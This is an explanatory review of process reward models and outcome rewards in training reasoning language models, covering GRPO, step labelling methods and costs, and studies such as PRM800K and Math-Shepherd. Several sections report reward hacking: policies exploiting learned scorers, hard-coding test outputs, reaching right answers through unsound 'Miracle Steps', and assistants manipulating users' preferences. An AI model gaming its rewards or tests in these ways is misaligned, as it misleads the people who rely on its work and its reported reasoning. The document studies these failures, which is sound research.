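# Process reward models and outcome rewards in language-model reasoning: labelling cost, distribution shift and reward hacking

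## How reasoning models are rewarded for answers and for steps

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution written by a language model. The simpler alternative, outcome reward, gives the whole solution a single score, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Developers use both to improve language models at multi-step problems, above all in mathematics and programming. They can pick the highest-scoring of several solutions or train the language model to write solutions that score well. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained a PRM on human judgements of individual steps, and much later work uses their definitions.

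PRMs have two well-known weaknesses. Step labels are expensive, and a language model can learn to exploit the PRM's scoring mistakes. Developers usually train a PRM once and then freeze it. Some researchers now argue for updating step rewards as the language model trains, which they say costs less and makes the rewards harder to exploit.

### From sampled text to a training signal

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can yield different solutions on different tries. Researchers call the model that writes the solutions the policy. A rollout is one sampled solution, or one sampled continuation of a partial solution.

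The policy usually writes out its reasoning before its answer. To score the reasoning, it must be divided into steps, usually by the crude rule that each new line starts a new step. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their policy to write in that format so that they could separate the steps. Reasoning has no natural unit, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a review by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), describes methods that merge neighbouring steps and others that give every token a value. A prefix is the question together with the first few steps.

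Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error. The policy generates solutions, a scorer assigns each one a number (the reward), and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of high-reward solutions more probable and those of low-reward solutions less probable. This doesn't require worked solutions for the policy to imitate.

"Well rewarded" needs a point of comparison. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes it from the policy's other attempts at the same question. The trainer samples a group of solutions, scores them all, and computes for each one

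advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If one of four solutions to a question is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right solution gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If two are right, each right solution gets +1 and each wrong one −1. If three are right, each gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

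In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) derived exactly how much a policy learns from a group of solutions when rewards are right-or-wrong. The update points from the wrong solutions towards the right ones, and its weight is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If k of G solutions are right, this is √(k(G − k))/G, which gives 0.5 for an even split of four, 0.433 for one right in four, and zero for a unanimous group, where all are right or all are wrong. Unanimous groups are common. A policy that solves a question one time in five will produce them in 41% of groups of four (0.2⁴ + 0.8⁴). On a large set of mathematics problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight.

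With outcome reward, GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Correct early steps in a failed solution therefore lose probability along with the step that went wrong. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for step rewards, which normalises the step scores across the whole group and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. Suppose a three-step solution has normalised scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −1.5. Tokens in steps 1, 2 and 3 then get advantages of −0.5, −1.0 and −1.5 respectively. The bad step is penalised most, but the good steps before it are penalised too.

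### Three scorers and one wrong sum

A pen costs 3 dollars and a notebook costs 5. Mia buys 4 pens and 6 notebooks and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does she get? The right answer is 8 dollars. A policy writes:

1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
2. The notebooks cost 6 × 5 = 30 dollars.
3. Together they cost 12 + 30 = 43 dollars.
4. The change is 50 − 43 = 7 dollars.
5. The answer is 7.

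Step 3 contains the mistake. Three kinds of scorer would return the following, with invented numbers for the two learned models.

| Scorer | What goes in | What comes out | Result here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | The final answer and the known answer | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Outcome reward model (ORM) | The question and the whole solution | One score | 0.08 |
| Process reward model (PRM) | The question and the steps so far, once per step | One score per step | 0.98, 0.97, 0.06, 0.10, 0.08 |

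The answer checker is a fixed program that compares the model's answer with a known one for mathematics and runs tests for code. It does not check the working, and it works only on problems that somebody has already solved or can easily test. An outcome reward model (ORM) can score answers to new questions, because developers train it to predict the checker's result from the solution alone. A process reward model (PRM) learns in much the same way from a label on each step. Both typically minimise −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], where y is the label (1 for good, 0 for bad) and r is the score. The ORM has one such term per solution and the PRM has one per step.

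For what follows, whether a reward comes from a program or a learned model matters more than whether it scores answers or steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) classes PRMs as learned models, because a PRM's score for a step is a prediction, and the policy can game it in a way that it cannot game an exhaustive programmatic check.

Step 4 is hard to label because its arithmetic is right (50 − 43 = 7), but Mia's change is not 7 dollars. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) handles this by labelling prefixes. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too, so the five labels are sound, sound, faulty, faulty, faulty. Lightman and colleagues labelled steps only up to the first incorrect one. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) define the PRM's task as finding that step, because "correct" becomes ambiguous after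 it. Under this convention, step labels carry the same information as a reliable verdict on the whole solution, except that they also locate the first mistake when there is one.

### Two meanings of a step score

The literature uses "PRM" for two kinds of model. A score of 0.97 on step 2 can mean that the step is very probably correct, or that a solution starting with steps 1 and 2 will very probably reach the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, would keep the name for models that judge the current step and call models that predict eventual success value models.

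The predictive reading is defined by a prefix's success probability, V(prefix), which is the chance that a given policy, continuing from that prefix, reaches the right answer. This probability can't be observed directly. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common estimate, K/N, where N is the number of continuations sampled and K is the number that succeed. The estimate is noisy. If the true value is 0.5 and N is 8, K falls between 2 and 6 in 93% of tries.

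In the Mia example, suppose V is 0.90 after steps 1 and 2. Three possible next steps, again with invented values, show how the two meanings differ.

| Next step | Correct? | V afterwards | Change in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together they cost 12 + 30 = 42 dollars. | Yes | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| Mia buys 4 + 6 = 10 items. | Yes | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Together they cost 12 + 30 = 43 dollars. | No | 0.20 | −0.70 |

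The count of items is correct but doesn't help solve the problem. A scorer of correctness gives it the highest score, while V falls because some continuations multiply ten by one of the prices. Lightman and colleagues gave their human labellers a "neutral" option for such steps, which covered suggestions that were poor but technically valid. A stricter notion of correctness excludes only some useless steps. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), on logic puzzles, calls a step valid if it follows from the problem. A valid step is also novel if it is more than a truism, does not merely restate a premise and does not already follow from earlier steps. The step "a pen costs 3 dollars" would fail the novelty test, but the count of items would arguably pass it despite being useless.

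The wrong sum shows the opposite mismatch, with V staying above zero because a few continuations go back and redo the addition. Zhang and colleagues treat such recoveries as noise, since a continuation can reach a right answer from a wrong step or a wrong answer from a right one, so its final answer doesn't establish whether the step was correct.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue instead, in *Rewarding Progress*, that a step reward should track how much the step changes V, because a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to the answer. This change is the step's advantage, shown in the last column of the table. Rewarding this change makes sense if the goal is more right answers, but a scorer that does not penalise the error 43 is unsuitable if readers need to rely on the working.

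V also depends on the policy. A very strong policy would solve Mia's problem from any of the three prefixes, and a very weak one would fail from all of them, so in either case V would barely change and would hardly distinguish the steps. Using the training policy's own V does not help either. Setlur and colleagues show that adding that policy's own step advantages as a reward gives the same policy update as outcome reward alone. They therefore measure progress with a second policy, which they call a prover.

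### Searching with a PRM and training against one

In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) divide the uses of PRMs into search at test time and reward during training.

The simplest search is best-of-N, in which the policy writes N complete solutions and the user keeps the one with the highest score. If each solution has a 20% chance of being right, at least one of eight is right 83% of the time, and a perfect scorer would find it. A PRM first has to turn its step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if one treats the scores as independent. The standard PRM in Li and colleagues' comparison averages them. Mia's faulty solution scores about 0.0005 by the product and 0.44 by the average. But the product penalises length, so five steps at 0.95 each come to 0.77 and ten come to 0.60.

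Beam search can use the scores before the solutions are complete because a PRM needs only the prefix. The program keeps a small number of prefixes, say two, samples three possible next steps from each, scores the six longer prefixes, keeps the best two and repeats. The choice of score affects which steps the search keeps. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, ranking by V keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05, because it started from a promising prefix, and discards one that raised the chance by 0.20 from a poorer prefix.

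When the scores serve as training rewards, the scorer's errors matter more because the policy itself changes. Suppose a PRM gives top marks to an odd phrase that the policy writes in one of every 10,000 solutions. In best-of-16 sampling, the phrase will appear for about one question in 625, and that rate will not rise because the policy is fixed. In training, the first rollout that contains the phrase earns a high reward, which makes the phrase more common in later batches.

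Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far best-of-N and reinforcement learning move from the original policy, using reward models for human preferences over whole responses. They used KL divergence, which measures how far one model's probabilities have moved from another's. Best-of-N stays close to the original policy, with a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and only 5.9 for N = 1,000. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from where the last one ended, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. However, divergence alone does not measure the harm from over-optimization. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal scores from the learned reward model, and best-of-N can also over-optimize that model.

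### Frozen scorers and changing policies

A static reward model is one that developers train beforehand and leave unchanged while the policy trains or searches.

A dynamic reward model keeps training on fresh rollouts while the policy trains. *DeepSeekMath* describes an early form, in which the researchers retrained the reward model between rounds on new samples from the policy, mixed with 10% of older data. The reward model stayed fixed within each round, so static and dynamic reward models differ partly in how often they are updated.

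Distribution shift is a difference between the text a reward model was trained on and the text it scores. A new subject, harder questions or a different layout of the working can cause it, and Liu and colleagues warn that most reward models perform poorly under such changes. Training the policy also causes shift, even when the questions stay the same, because it changes the text the policy generates.

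Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what its designers wanted to measure. Gadetsky and colleagues describe the policy exploiting spurious patterns in a PRM without reasoning any better. Hacking requires a policy that has gained from the scorer's errors. Distribution shift can happen without hacking, as when someone applies a PRM for school arithmetic to geometry proofs. *VeriGate* (2026) gives both problems as reasons not to rely on PRM scores as the main reward in training.

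## What final-answer rewards miss and what they do well

Rewarding only what an answer checker can confirm avoids a learned scorer's mistakes, but it has two weaknesses. Every step of a solution receives the same reward, and a right answer receives full reward even if it rests on bad reasoning. Sampling more solutions can make up for the first weakness, though it takes more compute, but it does not stop bad reasoning from being rewarded.

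### One verdict for every step

Suppose a policy gets each step right with probability 0.95, independently of the other steps, and any wrong step makes the final answer wrong. The table shows how much we can then learn about any one step from the checker's verdict.

| Steps in the solution | Chance of a right answer | Chance that a given step is wrong, if the answer is wrong | Gain in expected reward from getting that step right |
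|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 22% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 36% | 7.8% | 0.38 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 5.4% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 0.006 |

If each step of a solution has a 5% chance of being wrong, learning that a five-step solution failed raises that chance to 22% for any given step. Learning that a 100-step solution failed leaves it at 5.0%, which gives almost no information about which step to discourage. A success would show that every step was correct, but only about one in 170 of the 100-step solutions succeeds. Lightman and colleagues make the same point about hard problems, where most sampled solutions contain an error somewhere and one more negative label adds little.

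When a final-answer reward penalises a failed solution, a larger share of the penalised steps are correct in longer solutions, even if the longer problems are no harder overall. If the policy solves half of its problems at either length, a given step is wrong in 26% of failed five-step solutions but in only 2.8% of failed 50-step ones. In the other 97% of the 50-step failures, the trainer penalises that step for a mistake elsewhere, although the step is correct.

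These misplaced penalties add noise rather than bias, because correct steps also appear in successful solutions, and over enough rollouts their rewards roughly average out to their true advantage. This averaging takes many rollouts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes training R1-Zero with 10,400 GRPO updates on 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions. Each solution could be up to 32,768 tokens long, later 65,536, and received one reward for its answer and one for its format.

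### Right answers from unsound reasoning

A solution that cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 is a false positive because it reaches the right answer through unsound reasoning. An answer checker gives it a reward of 1 every time, so extra rollouts only reinforce the mistake.

The most detailed study of such solutions comes from Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with outcome reward on about 9,000 mathematics problems, and collected four of its solutions to each of 170 test questions, mostly competition questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways the model had reached right answers through bad reasoning. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training judged the solutions and revised the list into six types.

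| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3 and declaring the rule true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writing the right value after a confused derivation that does not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
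| Outcome irrelevance | Getting −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These errors are not equally serious. A student who forgets to rule out x = 0 has usually understood the problem, while a Miracle Step replaces the derivation. In total, human reviewers found unsound reasoning in 152 of the 403 solutions they checked from the outcome-trained model, or 38%.

To find out where Miracle Steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer immediately, with no working, and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test set. Sixty-four random guesses between 0 and 999, the range they give for answers in the AIME (an American mathematics competition), would include it about 6% of the time. The right answer was among the 64 for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with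 other false positives. The researchers suspect that the model often remembers the answer from its original training data and jumps to it when the derivation fails. They acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational and that easy problems or good guessing may also contribute.

Stronger models made the same kinds of mistake. The researchers picked 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning, and had people check one solution per question from each of four leading models of 2025. The annotators found unsound reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions likely to produce false positives. o4-mini's working was also so terse that the annotators found it hard to assess.

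As a remedy, the researchers trained a second model to score each solution out of 10 against a rubric that Gemini had written for the problem. This model gives the whole solution one score, so it is not a PRM, but the score depends on the reasoning. They then trained the same small policy on these scores instead of on answer checks. With 1,024 attempts per problem on the 2024 AIME, the outcome-trained policy reached a right answer at least once on 57.9% of problems, but it reached one with reasoning that Gemini accepted on only 26.7%. Rubric training raised the second figure to 62.6%. Gemini counted 71% fewer Miracle Steps, down from 175 to 50, but harmless slips of the "outcome irrelevance" type rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer.

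The 71% probably overstates the improvement. It leaves out flawed solutions that had a perfect rubric score, which rubric training cannot discourage. Gemini is also a strict judge, and it rejected 93 of 555 solutions that people considered sound. People's verdicts show a much smaller improvement. They found unsound reasoning in 153 of 457 solutions with right answers after rubric training (33%, against 38% before). The rubric-trained policy does still find more sound solutions.

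An ordinary PRM would not have been an easy fix. It can locate mistakes in principle but still overlook the ones that lead to right answers. Mang and colleagues tested one on spotting false positives, and it scored 0.38 on F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The rubric model scored 0.69.

### Two early comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of right-answer solutions in which human raters found at least one wrong step, so it measures false positives.

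The outcome-based policy started with five worked examples in its prompt and then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The process-based policy trained to imitate solutions written by people. Each policy generated 96 solutions per test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected among them. Some policies also trained against the reward model.

| How the policy learned | What chose the solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
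|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer checks | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Rewards from an ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then rewards from an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then rewards from a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

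The choice of supervision made little difference to final-answer accuracy. Training with answer checks came within two percentage points of training on human-written solutions, while using one to four tokens of supervision per question instead of hundreds. But the outcome-based policy did much worse on reasoning. One of its solutions correctly works out that a man uses six face masks a day, then doubles the six to find the number for two days because "there are 2 days in a day", and reaches the right answer of 12.

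The trace error rates are rough estimates, because they come from only 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% rate is midway between 7.9%, which counts an error only if both raters found one, and 31.7%, which counts an error if either did. The 11.4% rate is likewise midway between 4.8% and 18.0%.

A policy trained on the scores of an outcome reward model (ORM), with no human-written solutions beyond its prompt and no step labels, had a trace error of 5.5%, less than half that of the policy trained on answer checks. Uesato and colleagues had their ORM predict after every step whether the final answer would be correct. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. If so, a learned model can turn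 outcome labels into something close to step supervision, at least on simple arithmetic, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. They warn that this may not hold in other domains.

Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems (the MATH dataset), far more step labels and a base model from the GPT-4 family. They kept one policy fixed, rather than training it with the rewards, and compared how well the reward models picked a right answer from many solutions. Their PRM, trained on about 800,000 human step labels, picked right answers for 78.2% of problems. Their ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM was right 72.9% of the time, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

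That comparison wasn't like for like. The ORM had ten times as many solutions to learn from, while the PRM's had been selected to be instructive. The researchers therefore ran a controlled version with smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained three series of reward models on identical solutions with different labels:

- step labels from the large PRM
- one verdict per solution from the large PRM
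- one verdict per solution from an answer checker

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. But whole-solution labels from the large PRM worked noticeably better than those from the checker, because the large PRM was better at judging solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Step labels therefore outperform answer checks partly because they locate the first mistake and partly because the checker accepts some solutions with wrong reasoning.

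The size of the advantage depends on which outcome labels serve as the baseline. Lightman and colleagues prefer the large PRM's verdicts, which give the smaller gap, arguing that MATH may exaggerate the problem of false positives. For a developer who has only a checker, the larger gap seems more relevant, since the large PRM was itself trained on step labels. Lightman and colleagues attribute the near-tie that Uesato and colleagues found to scale. In the Lightman data, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better than outcome labels as their number grew.

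### When outcome data are enough in principle

These experiments leave open whether outcome labels lack information that learning requires or whether training methods just make poor use of them. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a theorem that supports the second explanation. It concerns a fixed dataset of n solutions, each with H steps and a known total reward, which is the sum of step rewards that the learner never sees. The learner picks the step-reward model whose predictions best add up to the known totals. With probability at least 1 − δ, that model's error in estimating a new policy's average reward is at most a constant times

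H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward models. C measures how well the data cover the new policy's behaviour, and is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any particular step in any particular situation more often than the policy that produced the data. Learning from known step rewards also requires more data as C grows, so hiding those rewards multiplies the data needed by at most a power of H. That factor can still be large. Keeping the bound the same for solutions ten times as long requires 1,000 times as many solutions.

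The theorem is surprising because errors in individual steps can cancel out in the total. A model that overrates one step by 0.5 and underrates the next by 0.5 still gets the total right. The proof relies on different solutions passing through the same situation, after which it no longer matters how they got there. The data then combine many beginnings with many endings, so an overrated beginning will sometimes be followed by an ending that does not cancel the error, and the total will be wrong.

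Once two solutions written by a language model differ, they never share a situation again, because the situation at each step is the whole text so far. Jia and colleagues note that C then becomes the coverage of entire solutions, which can grow exponentially with length. If a new policy is twice as likely to take each of 20 particular steps, C is 2²⁰, or about a million. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that all the data were collected beforehand, whereas GRPO samples new solutions during training. The theorem therefore guarantees little for language models. This doesn't favour step labels, because learning from them also needs data in proportion to C in the worst case.

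### Turning outcomes into step rewards

If the information is already in the outcomes, a better method should be able to extract more of it. Setlur and colleagues did this without human step labels. They kept the outcome reward and added a bonus for each step. The bonus was a constant times the change in their prover's probability of success, as predicted by a trained scorer.

The bonuses don't change which solutions are best. Suppose the prover's success probability starts at 0.5 and goes to 0.7, 0.6 and finally 1. The changes are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.4, which add up to 0.5, the final outcome minus the starting value. Every solution to the question has the same starting value, so the summed bonuses rank solutions exactly as the checker does. Jia and colleagues prove more generally that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards without changing the best policy.

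Rewarding the success probability itself has no such guarantee, and they construct a case in which it leads to a policy that falls at least a third of a point short on a scale from 0 to 1. If a language model's success probability is 0.9, every restatement of the question would earn another 0.9, whereas a reward for the change in success probability would be zero. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded success probability under strong provers, their policies ended up merely rephrasing the question.

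The prover's strength matters too. One option is a prover that makes K attempts with the policy and succeeds if any of them does. Suppose a step raises the policy's own chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3. With four attempts, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.76, a larger gain that makes the step's value much easier to detect. With 32 attempts, it rises from 0.97 to almost 1, so the step earns almost no bonus. In tests with beam search, four attempts worked best. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter prover was the better choice even for a 9-billion-parameter policy.

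On MATH, both policies were more than 7 percentage points more accurate with the bonuses than with outcome reward alone, whereas earlier PRMs with automatic labels had improved on ORMs by only 1–2%. The smaller policy reached a given accuracy about six times faster, and the larger one sped up by a similar amount. These speed-ups are measured in training iterations, so they exclude the rollouts needed to train the scorer. The bonuses also preserved variety in the solutions. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the smaller policy trained on outcome reward alone solved fewer problems than the fine-tuned model that preceded it, because its solutions had become too alike.

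The scorer stayed frozen throughout training. The policies being trained soon became stronger than its provers, yet the gains continued. Setlur and colleagues expected an updated prover to do better still but could not test this.

This method addresses the shared verdict but not false positives, since the prover also succeeds whenever the checker accepts its final answer. A Miracle Step would even earn a large bonus, because it raises the chance of a right answer from low to nearly certain.

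### Why DeepSeek relied on answer checks

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a learned reward. An answer checker supplied one reward, and a fixed rule gave another when the policy put its reasoning between the required markers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a majority vote over several solutions raised it to 86.7%. Sampling at the scale used in training overcame much of whatever noise came from giving every step in a solution the same reward.

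An answer checker applies the same standard throughout training, however much the policy's writing changes. It needs no step labels, and checking the answer to a 500-step solution takes about as much work as checking the answer to a five-step one. *DeepSeek-R1* avoids learned reward models on reasoning tasks, whether they score answers or steps, because the researchers had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), two further reasons for giving them up were that steps are hard to define in general reasoning and that intermediate steps are hard to check for correctness. The same summary quotes DeepSeek's view that a model-based process reward "inevitably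 leads to reward hacking".

DeepSeek's "inevitably" is too strong. Setlur and colleagues trained against a frozen step scorer and got more correct answers, though their models were much smaller and they kept the outcome reward. DeepSeek itself used learned reward models for R1 where no checker was available, such as for helpfulness and safety. It limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

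DeepSeek also wanted to let the policy find its own way of reasoning, hypothesising that human patterns would hold it back. R1-Zero's solutions were accurate but hard to read, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the researchers added a reward for one property of the visible reasoning, the proportion of words in the target language, which they measured by counting words. They accepted a slight loss of performance as a result.

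A fixed checker also has fixed gaps, and a policy can learn to exploit them. Mang and colleagues mention code that passes a set of tests by returning hard-coded outputs. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. In school arithmetic, checking the final answer comes close to such a measure if only the answer matters, but not if a student has to learn from the working.

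### The safety argument for rewarding steps

Some researchers favour process supervision for reasons largely unrelated to accuracy. Lightman and colleagues call it inherently safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas a good outcome is only a proxy for good behaviour that a model may learn to exploit. They add that the safer method didn't reduce accuracy in their experiments, since the PRM also found more right answers. But those experiments used the PRM to select among solutions from a fixed policy, so they don't show how a policy behaves after training on step rewards.

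Uesato and colleagues give a more specific version of the argument. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could increase its reward by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, a later change in their preferences does not raise the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't encourage the manipulation. Mathematics is a poor place to test this because a wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong, whereas in other settings bad behaviour may be what produces a good rating.

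The argument depends on people understanding the steps they rate. For example, anyone can compare two chip designs by area and power consumption, but judging the individual design decisions takes an expert. The argument also applies only to scorers meant to approximate human judgement of the steps. If a PRM predicts success instead, it rewards any step that leads to the measured outcome, even an incorrect one. Even accurate scoring of the written steps may miss what matters, because a model's written reasoning need not match the computation that produced its answer, as Uesato and colleagues caution. Rewarding visible reasoning can also make it less informative to the people who monitor it.

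## What step labels cost to produce

An answer checker cannot judge individual steps, so developers get step labels from people, from a language model's attempts to finish a partial solution, or from a second model's assessment of the reasoning. In one comparison, PRMs trained on human labels were best at finding mistakes, but collecting human labels takes thousands of hours. Labels from sampled completions require dozens of extra model runs per solution and are often wrong on hard problems. Newer methods need far fewer resources, but each still depends on known answers or a capable second model.

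### Human marking

The best-known human step labels are in PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues collected with the data-labelling company Scale. Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to check. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. All remaining steps are negative. The labellers could see the right final answer but not a worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one method.

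At first, labellers judged several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, because many solutions continued through reasonable steps that made no progress, and it produced only about 5% of the data. For the rest, labellers received complete solutions and stopped at the first step they marked negative.

Stopping at the first mistake also keeps the cost of step labels close to that of judging the whole solution. Without an answer to check against, a person has to look for the first mistake anyway to tell whether a solution is right. Step labels are therefore much more expensive than outcome labels only where a program can check the answer. For a written proof, paying a person to produce either kind of label would cost about the same.

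A PRM learns little from obvious mistakes, so the researchers chose which solutions to have labelled. In each of ten rounds, they sampled many solutions per problem, ranked them with their current PRM, and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers. The PRM had misjudged at least one step in each of these. The researchers retrained the PRM on the new labels before the next round.

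In a smaller experiment, where the large PRM supplied the labels instead of people, this kind of selection made each label worth about 2.6 ordinary ones. But the selecting model was trained only once. When the researchers retrained it between rounds, as they had for PRM800K, training became unstable and the results were no better. The gain for PRM800K is therefore unknown.

Before joining the main phase, each labeller had to match the researchers' marks on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers also mixed 10 to 20 check problems into each round and dropped labellers whose quality fell too far. The 75% threshold was an entry requirement and doesn't measure how often the finished labels are wrong.

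The labellers produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained after the researchers removed the check questions and the steps that labellers could not finish. At an assumed 30 seconds per label, the original set would take about 9,000 hours, or four and a half years for one full-time worker.

### Sampled continuations

To avoid this labour, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined a good step in *Math-Shepherd* as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. They cut each solution after every step and had a language model, the completer, finish it several times. An answer checker then compared each final answer with the known one. The step's hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. Its soft label is the share that succeed, which is the K/N estimate of success probability. If two of eight continuations succeed,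 the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25.

The researchers built their training data by having two models generate 15 solutions each to every problem. A 7-billion-parameter completer then generated eight continuations from each step. Removing duplicates left about 440,000 labelled solutions.

If a question has 15 solutions of ten steps each, labelling every step with eight continuations takes 15 × 10 × 8 = 1,200 extra continuations, or 80 for each solution. Outcome labels need only the 15 solutions and a check of each answer.

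The difference is smaller when measured in text, because a continuation is shorter than a full solution. In a ten-step solution, the completer has nine steps left to write after step 1 and one after step 9. With eight continuations from each step, it writes 8 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) = 360 steps. Adding the original ten gives 370 steps, or 37 times as much text as the solution alone.

| Continuations per step | Extra samples per ten-step solution | Total text, relative to the solution alone |
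|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10 times |
| 4 | 40 | 19 times |
| 8 | 80 | 37 times |

Researchers can therefore quote multiples of 10, 20 or 80 for much the same procedure, depending on how many continuations they sample and whether they count samples or text. Some multiples don't measure labelling cost. For example, *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) reports that a step scorer trained only on outcome labels, using less than 1/38 of the training data, beat a Math-Shepherd-style one. That figure compares the amount of data each method needed.

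A fixed budget can go toward more solutions or more continuations of each step. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) favours more solutions, arguing that their variety probably makes the PRM robust to slightly less accurate labels.

### Searching for the first error

Most of these continuations are unnecessary if the aim is only to find the first mistake. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, developed a method called OmegaPRM that uses binary search instead. Suppose a 16-step solution has a wrong answer and its first error is in step 11. With eight continuations per test, the search goes as follows:

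1. After step 8, at least one continuation succeeds, so the error is in steps 9 to 16.
2. After step 12, none succeeds, so the error is in steps 9 to 12.
3. After step 10, at least one succeeds, so the error is in step 11 or 12.
4. After step 11, none succeeds, so step 11 is the first error.

At eight continuations per test, four tests take 32 continuations, whereas testing all 16 steps takes 128. The reduction is larger for longer solutions. A 64-step solution needs six tests, or 48 continuations, instead of 512.

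If any test gives a misleading result, the search continues in the wrong half of the solution. If each of the four tests were independently right 90% of the time, all four would be right only 66% of the time.

OmegaPRM also keeps every continuation it samples and can later search the failed ones for errors. It gives priority to failed continuations that follow a promising prefix, since the model should have been able to avoid those mistakes. With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million training examples, compared with 200,000 from testing every step. Much of that 75-fold gain must come from reusing continuations, because the search alone saves only a factor of four on a 16-step solution.

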